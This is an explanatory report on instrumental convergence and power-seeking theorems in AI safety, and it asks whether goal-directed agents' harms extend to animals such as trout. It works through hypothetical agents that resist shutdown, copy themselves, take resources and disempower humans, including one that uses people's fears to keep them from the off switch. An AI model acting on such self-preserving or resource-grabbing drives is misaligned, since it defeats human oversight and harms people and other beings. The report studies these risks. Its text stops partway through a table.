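# Why goal-directed AI agents may gain from harming humans, and whether the same holds for other beings

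## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In AI safety, the thesis supports an argument that a capable AI system could do catastrophic harm to humans without wanting to. The argument dates from the late 2000s, and philosophers and computer scientists still dispute it. They mostly discuss the effects on humans, although nothing in the reasoning is specific to humans.

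Suppose an AI system's only aim is to prove mathematical theorems. It runs a computing centre beside a river, and with more electricity it could prove more theorems each year. A dam would supply the electricity, but it could harm the trout that spawn downstream and a town that relies on the river for drinking water and irrigation. The system is not trying to harm either, but its aim takes only the number of theorems into account, so it has a reason to build the dam. The same would be true if its aim were to win chess games or make paperclips. This example illustrates the argument, but people disagree about how often real situations resemble it and how far a real system would go.

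### Goals, policies and rewards

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to achieve some outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that the worry depends on AI systems being good at the tasks that bring power, not on their being conscious or having humanlike beliefs and desires.

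A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For the system by the river, theorems are the final goal and electricity is an instrumental one. Agents with very different final goals can share an instrumental goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to drivers bound for very different places, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. An agent whose goal is to do nothing gains little from extra resources, which is why Bales and colleagues speak of a wide variety of goals rather than all goals. An agent also drops an instrumental goal when it no longer helps. If solar panels were cheaper than a dam, the system would buy solar panels and the trout would live, so the harm depends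 on the prices of different sources of electricity as well as on the system's aim.

Formal models make this precise with a few more terms. A state describes the world at one moment. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, and a reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of those numbers. Suppose the system can prove 1,000 theorems a year without the dam and 1,001 with it. If building the dam uses nothing the system could have used to prove more theorems, then the system builds it under every optimal policy. One extra theorem is enough because the reward function gives no weight to the town's water.

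The term "selection pressure" appears often in this literature, with two meanings. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher whose work features in much of the debate, uses it for the reason one policy scores highest in a search that rates every policy the agent could follow by the reward function. If the top policy scores highest because it dams the river, the selection pressure is the advantage of having more electricity. This definition applies even if no one trains an agent.

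Other writers mean a process that makes some kinds of agent more common than others. Training is one such process. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a reward signal, and the training procedure then modifies the system to do better next time. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro describes two more, markets and biological evolution, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg, and rivals have an incentive to find and exploit such weaknesses. Competition therefore pushes agents to pursue their goals consistently.

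Training can produce a system that doesn't follow the best-scoring policy. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields because they helped against the monsters, but it kept picking them up in places with no monsters. An optimal policy would have ignored the shields there, since collecting them wasted effort. Turner himself has since warned against treating a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals. He argues that reward in training acts more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. The argument about power is primarily about best-scoring policies, and showing that trained systems behave like them requires separate evidence.

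### What it means for a being to lose out

To say what the town and the trout lose, Turner uses the notion of attainable utility: how well a given agent could achieve a given goal from the present state of the world. In the formal models, for a reward function $R$ and a starting state $s$, it is

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the policies open to the agent, $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In words: start from here, consider everything the agent could do, and take the best total it could expect. Say a trout scores 1 for every season in which it has running water, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. While the river can run for ever, its attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. A permanent dam that dries out the riverbed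 takes it to 0.

Turner explains why he measures harm this way in the discussion under his post *Attainable Utility Theory*. He complains that earlier writing on how to limit an AI system's impact had mostly counted changes to objects, such as broken vases, when what people want is to remain able to get what they want. A reader gave the example of a taxi driver who hears a passenger's destination. The driver's plans change completely, but if one address is as good as another, the driver can still do equally well, and Turner accepts that this is not an impact in his sense. The measure also depends on whose goal it is. In one of Turner's examples, the sea covers a forest, which makes deer much less likely to survive there and fish more likely to.

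Turner calculates attainable utility from the agent's own beliefs, so the dam does not reduce it for a townsperson who has not heard about the dam. Trout presumably form few beliefs about dams, so it seems more useful to calculate their attainable utility from the facts.

In Turner's terms, an event is a subjective catastrophe for a being if it destroys that being's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe does this to many kinds of beings at once. His example is a meteor hitting the Earth. Before the impact, humans, an AI and trout can all survive and look at blue things, but only the humans and the AI can build red cubes and promote human values. After the impact, none of them can do much of anything.

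On a smaller scale, the dam is a catastrophe for the trout and a setback for the town, which might bring in water from elsewhere, but the system gains from it. If the system went on to cover the valley and then the region with computing centres, the number of losers would grow until the catastrophe counted as "objective", even though one agent benefited. The argument predicts harm of this kind, in which an agent improves its own prospects by gathering resources at others' expense, unlike a meteor, which ruins everyone's prospects.

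Turner concedes that almost any event is a catastrophe for some conceivable goal. For an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, the first tied shoe is a catastrophe. If such goals counted equally, the word "catastrophe" would mean very little. Turner answers that human goals are less fragile, because people with energy, time and competence can rebuild, and a bad event in one place does not spoil what they can achieve in another. He considers a trauma that leaves only humans unable to get what they want. The trauma would also make people worse at building red cubes and at staying alive, so they would lose power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, even though the catastrophe looks peculiar to human values. He concludes that most human catastrophes are objective ones.

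That seems roughly right for humans. It is less clear for a trout, which has few substitutes for cold running water and cannot rebuild a river. An event that is minor for everyone else can destroy everything that an animal with such narrow needs depends on.

### What the agent knows about the being

If the system's model of the valley includes slopes, water volumes and the price of concrete but no fish, it does not represent the trout. A more detailed model might include trout as objects of a certain size that clog the turbines, but not what they seek or avoid. It would then represent the trout but not their preferences. Alternatively, the model might include the facts that trout need clean gravel and moving water and that the townspeople want to drink, but the system might give these facts a weight of zero.

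The dam is built in all three cases, and a standard formal definition of indifference covers them all. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions and scores each one separately. The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i(s_i) = U_i(s'_i)$ for every pair of states $s_i$ and $s'_i$ the region could be in, so whatever the agent does there, it does for the sake of other regions. Indifference in this sense depends only on what the agent values, regardless of what it knows.

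An agent's knowledge of a being still affects what the agent can do. If it does not represent the being at all, it cannot bargain with it, deceive it or set out to remove it, and any harm is a side effect that the agent will never notice. An agent that understands the town's preferences could offer the town a pipeline in return for the valley, if that takes fewer resources than a fight. It could also use people's fears to keep them away from the off switch. Humans are probably the beings whose preferences a capable agent has most reason to learn, since they can shut it down and it helps to predict when they will try. Trout cannot shut it down, so it has less reason to learn theirs. Whether the argument extends from humans to other beings may therefore depend on which of these relations is involved.

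A reward function can also give weight to something that matters to beings the system doesn't know about. If it included the level of the river, the trout would benefit even though the system had no information about them. Turner deliberately sought a similar result in his early research. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that he had wanted an agent that could be more or less unaware of the true human goal and still produce a good outcome.

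### Where the argument comes from

Most later writers cite the version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. In the talk based on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. It can't win games while switched off, so it has reason to resist being switched off and to copy itself onto other machines. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro says in the talk that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and that in getting them "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt", which is not limited to humans. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

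Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very capable system will be benevolent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists this thesis among the further premises needed to get from power-seeking to catastrophe. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, including self-preservation, better technology and resources, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His example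 is an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with humans while that yielded more decimals, but would turn on them once it expected more from destroying them. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. He also allowed that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy means of expansion or has rivals as strong as itself.

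Writers have since taken four positions on these claims. Turner holds that most goals reward gaining power at others' expense, a view he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture and supports with theorems about power-seeking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that indifference alone makes an agent dangerous, because an agent that places no value on a region has reason to use up whatever is in it. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* extends the danger to all sentient life that began on Earth. On a third view, a being's fate depends on its strength and usefulness, because the agent would weigh what it would gain by removing the being against what it would lose in a fight and by giving up trade. In a reply to Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humans would add only between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources. The philosopher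 David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes Bostrom's claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it, and argues that neither shows they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

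## The case that most goals reward gaining power at others' expense

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they give the system a proxy objective that captures only part of what they want. Under Goodhart's law, the usual account of what goes wrong with proxies, a system optimising a proxy will do worse at the real aim. Turner told AXRP that he did not think this could explain results so bad "that you just die", and that he sees power-seeking as a large part of the explanation. More control over the future helps an agent whether its goal is slightly wrong or absurd. If the harm lies in what the agent takes to get that control, a slightly wrong goal could harm people as much as an absurd one.

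### The conjecture and its exceptions

This is the thought behind Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power ..."

A goal is aligned here if every optimal policy for it does what people want, and otherwise it is unaligned. This depends on the policies' effect on people, whatever the agent intends. Turner considers only policies that stay optimal as the agent comes to care more about the future, which excludes those that suit only a short-sighted agent. The catastrophe is one for humanity. The policies must be optimal in the real world or another setting complex enough to contain several agents, since playing noughts and crosses optimally harms nobody. "Because of" refers to selection pressure, here the advantage of having more power. Turner also assumes a single capable AI and sets aside what might happen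 if many people deploy such systems.

He derives the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high as long as humans keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control from humans only as a way to gain power for its own goal. If both are true, a catastrophe for humanity involves losing control to an agent that gains power by taking it. The first claim fits humans much better than trout, which have never controlled the future. A dam can ruin their prospects without anyone taking power from them.

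Turner illustrates the harm with a settlement on good land. Someone seizes it from the people who built it, fortifies it and hires guards to keep them out. The occupier can farm and trade there, and could even give the builders what they want by handing the land back. But the occupier has no reason to, and the builders can now do very little with the land.

He allows three kinds of exception. If the only optimal policy for a goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but harmless. An "evil" goal, one that values harm to humans for its own sake, has a catastrophic optimal policy for reasons unrelated to power. An AI can also cause a catastrophe by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war.

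One reader of the conjecture worried that people would confuse two versions of it. As worded, it states that unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic because of power-seeking. Turner seemed to mean that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. The reader compared the wording to the sentence "people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen". That sentence is true, but it doesn't imply that people with oxygen would survive, since they would die on the moon from other causes.

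Turner told AXRP that an AI that isn't seeking power may not carry out the plan you would most prefer, but at least it isn't ruining you. That reassurance depends on the conditional version, and the power grid is already a counterexample to a strict reading of that version. Someone could also accept the conditional version and still think that few unaligned goals are catastrophic.

### A formula for power

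Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied the mathematics for the part of the conjecture about incentives. They measure power by averaging attainable utility over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before. $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions that sets how heavily each goal counts. $R$ is one reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is its attainable utility, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and cannot change that reward.

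The fraction in front converts total future reward into reward per step. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every future step gets $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ brings this total back to 1. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per future step that the agent could secure, averaged over goals. The trout in the previous section had an attainable utility of 10 before the dam, when $\gamma$ was 0.9. If living in running water were the only goal in $\mathcal{D}$, the trout's POWER would be $(0.1/0.9) \times (10-1) = 1$ before the dam and 0 after it.

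The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ can change the result completely. If the distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most" goals that did not depend on picking a convenient distribution.

### Counting the goals on each side

Their method is easiest to follow in a small case from a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose that going left means running into a ghost, which ends the game, and that going right lets the player finish at either a cherry or an apple. The agent cares only about where it finishes. Give the three endings the rewards 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do it:

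| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six rows, and the count would be the same for any three distinct numbers. In any row where left is best, swapping the ghost's reward with either the cherry's or the apple's makes right best. Each goal that favours the ghost therefore yields two goals that favour survival, and no two ghost-favouring goals yield the same one.

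The POWER formula also favours going right. Let each reward be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. On the left the agent gets whatever the ghost is worth, which is 1/2 on average. On the right it takes the better of two draws. The chance that both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the average of the larger one is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Now suppose shutdown is one of $n$ possible endings, and an agent that stays on can choose any of the other $n-1$. If $n$ distinct rewards are assigned to the endings at random, shutdown gets the highest reward with probability $1/n$. Staying on is therefore better in a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of the orderings, or 99% when there are 100 endings. If the rewards are instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected reward of the best ending for an agent that stays on is also $(n-1)/n$, compared with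 1/2 for shutdown.

The average rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. Going from one available ending to ten raises POWER from 0.5 to about 0.91, and going from ten to a thousand adds only another 0.09. An agent that can get the extra endings without giving anything up will still take them if one of them is the best, but on these assumptions an agent with a typical goal gains little from the later ones. This affects how much an agent would give up to get more options.

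Turner and colleagues generalise the exchange of rewards. Suppose that what the agent can do after going right includes a copy of everything it can do after going left, once we relabel some states by swapping them in pairs. Suppose too that the agent can't reach either set of states by another route. Then take any reward function and list all the ways of shuffling its numbers among the states. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour going right as favour going left. This holds for every starting reward function, so nobody has to estimate how likely each goal is. But "most" then means most of the shuffles, and Turner and colleagues concede that designers, who usually try to specify a good goal, may be more likely to write down some shuffles than others.

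This version applies no matter how much the agent cares about the future, but it requires an exact copy. Turner gave an example of one on AXRP. Before going to the grocery store, you can ring a friend to ask for a lift, or ring them and say "I hate you". After the insult, you can do everything you could have done after asking for the lift, except get it. Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most open some options while closing others.

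A second theorem covers more environments but only the most far-sighted agents, those that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average depends only on the state or repeating cycle of states in which it ends up. For any given state, most shuffles of any reward function make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot that is better off not ending up in the middle of a room can still cross it, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid being shut down at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible.

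The conclusion depends on how the model divides the world into states. The interviewer on AXRP asked what would happen if Pac-Man showed the same "game over" screen after every game. Turner accepted that the most far-sighted agents would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, because every game would end in the same state. If the screen shows the final board, there are thousands of possible endings and the tendency returns. It seems odd that an incentive to survive should depend on what a screen displays, and Thorstad bases one of his objections on modellers' ability to redefine the shutdown state.

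Optimal policies don't always maximise POWER either. Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and who could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds power, but going at once is quicker for nearly every destination. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move that leads to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn goals. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, so a move that helps greatly with a few goals can lead to more POWER than a move that is better for most of them.

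*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. Instead, the agent follows a decision tree to a final outcome, and its goal can rank the outcomes in any way. Power is the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one branch offers everything another does and something more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to take it. If the branch extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost certainly take it, and will accept some risk to get there. If the larger range contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is guaranteed only to be at least as likely to choose the larger range. Few choices outside idealised cases meet the stricter conditions.

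### Agents that learn, and agents that make mistakes

Turner and colleagues' main measure of power assumes that an agent follows the best of all possible policies, which no real system computes. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they instead use the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five possible endings, two of which an agent would almost never find by trial and error. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three endings, and to 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five. An agent can therefore gain power by learning about its surroundings, without taking anything from others.

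Turner and Tadepalli show that the counting argument doesn't need optimal agents either. They consider any procedure that takes some setting as input and produces a decision. The setting might be a reward function or anything else that designers can adjust. They call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if shuffling the setting can turn a choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If there are $n$ separate ways to do this for every setting, and they never produce the same result twice, then at least $n$ times as many shuffled settings lead to the second set as to the first. Turner and colleagues had asked whether many such exchanges would strengthen the tendency beyond a bare majority, and this theorem shows that they would. The Pac-Man case has two exchanges, which is why the ratio is four to two.

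Some of the procedures that qualify are very simple. One ignores its goal and picks an ending at random, so it survives two times in three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. "Power-seeking" is a loose description of these agents, since nothing in them aims at survival. The theorem describes how often a procedure ends up in the larger set of outcomes, and further argument is needed to show that a capable agent would work to get there. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always walks into the ghost, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

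Turner and Tadepalli also consider a harder case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so under most reward functions the player does better by leaving. Whether a trained agent actually leaves depends on the training method. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to get out of the room, so changing the reward could not make it leave. Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, explores well enough that changing the reward probably would change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and so show these tendencies more strongly. Turner (2022) writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial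 Intelligence*, that the more power is at stake, the greater the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking.

The tendency to survive also depends on what the rewards attach to. It appears when they attach to where the agent ends up. If they attach to the agent's first move instead, most shuffles favour one of the four moves other than climbing down the ladder, so most agents die if climbing down is the only way to survive.

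Training raises a different difficulty because it is supposed to select good goals, not random ones. To work out which goals remain possible after training, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour was therefore optimal for both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and training left open which goal it would learn. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end.

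Krakovna and Kramar consider such an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so any shuffle of their rewards fits the training record equally well. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, we can get another goal that fits by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit again and again. Under the new goal, repeated visits to that state are worth more than shutting down, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With $n$ such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, or nine tenths when $n = 9$.

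Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, some of which are demanding. The agent has to learn a goal, and every goal that fits the training record must be equally likely. No reward can be negative, so the agent never has a reason to shut down to escape something worse. In their model the agent also collects the reward for shutdown only once, while it can return to other states repeatedly, which favours staying on. The equal-likelihood assumption seems the most doubtful, since training could favour simpler goals, or goals close to the intended one, even where the record doesn't distinguish them. Turner later warned that reward is not the same as a trained system's goal, which is another reason for caution.

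### Goals that depend on a few features

Shuffling rewards freely among states produces many goals that no one would write down. A football program, for example, gets points for touchdowns, not for an arbitrary list of a trillion configurations of the field. Turner took up this problem after the first theorems. He argued that in practice reward depends on a few weighted features of the world, so we should shuffle the weights instead.

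This can strengthen the tendency. In one of his examples, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. If each state has its own reward, the highest is on the right in three fifths of the shuffles, while the original theorem guarantees only half. If reward instead depends only on the shape drawn on the floor, the fraction rises to two thirds, because both states on the left have triangles, while the right has a circle and a star.

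Basing rewards on features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", exchanging their weights turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death, so the split is even. With a separate reward for each state, goals favouring survival might have outnumbered those favouring death by a thousand to one in the same environment. In some cases the theorems don't apply at all. Suppose the features are map coordinates, and the left path ends at (−1, −1) and the right path at (1, 1). Agents with positive weights go right and agents with negative weights go left, and exchanging the two weights never changes which endpoint an agent prefers.

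Whether rewards are positive or negative also matters in more complex games. Turner imagines training a system to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that gives a weight to each resource it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, the system learns to gather that resource and to stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. Designers who want useful work will presumably choose positive weights, so the negative case offers little reassurance.

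The tendency disappears if a goal can depend on the agent's whole record of actions and observations. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons ten times and dies if it presses the left button first. It can still press the buttons after death, but nothing happens. Of the 1,024 possible records, 512 begin with left and 512 with right, so goals that rank complete records divide evenly between favoring death and favoring survival. If the goal depends only on what the agent sees, the 512 fatal records count as one, because they all show the same blank screen. Survival still offers 512 different outcomes if every sequence of presses looks different to a survivor, so most of these goals favor survival. Turner concludes that the structure of the environment isn't enough to produce instrumental convergence, which also depends heavily on assumptions about the goal. The goals people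 give machines are usually about results, and the tendency is strong for such goals.

### The missing step to other beings

These theorems concern only one agent and the states it can reach. Suppose the system that aims to dam the river could be in a valley with a town or in an empty one. If the townspeople cannot interfere and the system's goals do not depend on them, the same actions lead to corresponding states in both valleys, so the system's POWER is the same, and so is the proportion of goals that favour the dam. People affect the calculation only if they can change what happens next, for example by blocking the construction or switching the system off. Even then, the formula has no term for how well they, or the trout, could achieve their own goals.

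The claim that this power comes at others' expense therefore needs separate support. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. In his thesis, Turner argues informally that agents with the wrong objectives will compete with humans because resources are limited. Thorstad points out that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which is far short of disempowering humanity.

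*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a survey of how deep learning might produce dangerous goals, cites the theorems and gives two more reasons to expect that AI systems would gain power at humanity's expense. First, many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum. Second, humans would probably use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which gives the system an incentive to disempower them first. Trout can't disable or correct an AI system, so an agent's reason to harm them would have to come from competition for something it can use.

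## The case that indifference endangers every being, human or not

People who clear a rainforest for timber or farmland rarely want to harm the animals in it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use this comparison to describe the usual worry that a misaligned AI agent will ruin others as a by-product of pursuing something else. The clearing is a catastrophe for the animals, although arguably a much smaller one than if people had set out to torture them.

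The argument from indifference applies to trout as directly as to people, because it doesn't depend on who controls the future. Turner's argument is about that control, which trout have never had. An agent can ruin a being without gaining from its weakness or knowing that it exists. The agent only needs a use for the being's land, water or energy, and no strong enough reason to leave them alone.

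### Regions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a model of a universe divided into regions. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among them. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources, return them or produce more. Resources can include energy and matter, the technology for turning one material into another, or the means of reaching a distant region. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources.

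In the example of the system by the river, the computing centre could be one region and the valley another. The system scores points for theorems stored in the centre and none for anything in the valley, so it is indifferent to the valley.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it borrows and at some point yields extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more than they took. A plan that borrows nothing is a "free lunch". A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it borrows only what those plans leave idle.

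They prove three theorems about such plans:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal plans. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. Taking them costs the agent nothing, so it may as well.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region, and a cheap lunch there would supply what it needs to do better elsewhere than it ever could without the region. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
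- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about the region, but only up to some amount, which is the difference in its score between the region's best and worst states. If it would gain more than that amount elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

Say the agent can score 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's state can add at most 3 to its score, the agent scores at most 13 by leaving the region alone and at least 14 by taking the resources, even if that leaves the region in its worst state. It therefore leaves the region alone only if the region's state can add at least 4.

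Even an agent that cares about the valley by 4 points or more may not leave it intact. It might give the valley 100 points if it holds a lake and none if it holds a river, in which case it would flood the valley to make a lake, even though it cares about the valley a great deal.

An agent can fall below the threshold because it cares too little about the region or because it has too much to gain elsewhere. When the agent fails humanity in these ways, Thorstad calls the first failure "catastrophic underweighting" and the second "rapid swamping". He argues that proponents have not yet shown why anyone would build an agent with either flaw.

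The theorems are also weaker than they seem. An agent "takes resources" from a region if anything it does there leaves it with more than it had before. Putting one solar panel on a barn roof would count, and the town could tolerate that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example to show how an agent might go on to take nearly everything.

### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. Each bit is either ordered (0 or 1) or disordered (X). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is the number of 1s in each region, weighted by how much it values that region.

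Here is a small case under these rules. There are two regions of four bits. One has inhabitants, reads 1001, and suits them as it is. The other is empty, reads 0000, and has a weight of 1. The outcome depends on the weight that the agent gives to the inhabited region:

| Weight of inhabited region | Inhabited region at the end | Empty region at the end | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
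| 0.6 | 1XX1 | 111X | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

With a weight of 0, the agent burns all four of the inhabitants' bits and uses the energy to fix the empty region. If it left the inhabitants alone, it would have to burn two of the empty region's bits to fix the other two, and would score only 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that every optimal plan burns all of the inhabited region's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the inhabited region has bits.

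With a weight of 0.6, the agent spares the two 1s. Burning both would get it one more 1 in the empty region, but it would lose 1.2 points and gain only 1 point. It still burns the two 0s, which matter to the inhabitants but are worth nothing to the agent.

With a weight of 2, the agent values the inhabited region more than the empty one and improves it. It burns three bits of the empty region for energy, spends two units turning the inhabitants' 0s into 1s, and uses the third to fix the one bit left.

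The inhabitants lose 1001 in every row. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that whatever the agent values, it will either use the region for resources or rearrange it to suit those values. In the valley, an agent that valued trees would plant them on the town's fields, and an agent that valued lakes would build the dam even if it had no use for electricity.

Some of these outcomes are worse than others. A region of 1111 still has all its bits in order, and inhabitants who could adapt might do quite well in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect humans to do badly because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and the agent pushes the world to an extreme.

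Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He adds that the weights in the Bit Universe presumably come from human designers, who could give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it.

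This is a fair reply for humans, although the last row of the table suggests that a large weight helps only if the agent also scores the right things. The reply is much weaker for the trout, since a designer would first have to think of them. Thorstad also suggests that an agent could estimate how likely humans are to judge an action morally catastrophic and lower the action's score accordingly. That would protect trout to the extent that those humans objected to losing them.

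### What a goal leaves out

The agent in the Bit Universe has a very crude goal, and designers would presumably try to include more of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines what happens when designers include only some of it. In the paper's model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited budget, so once it runs out, more of one means less of another.

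They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher on the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only the first two into the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. As the system optimises the proxy, the total value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

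This report adapts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example by making the four attributes the welfare levels of townspeople, farmers, trout and otters. The lowest possible level is 0, and the squares of the levels may again sum to at most 100. If each group starts at 5, the squares sum to exactly 100 and total welfare is 20. An agent that counts the townspeople and farmers equally and leaves out the animals will raise each human group's welfare to about 7.07 (the square root of 50) and reduce that of the trout and otters to 0. Total welfare falls to about 14.1, because the people gain about 4.1 between them and the animals lose 10.

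The route there is worth following, including what happens if the people start out worse off than the animals:

| Townspeople and farmers, each | Trout and otters, each | Total |
|---|---|---|
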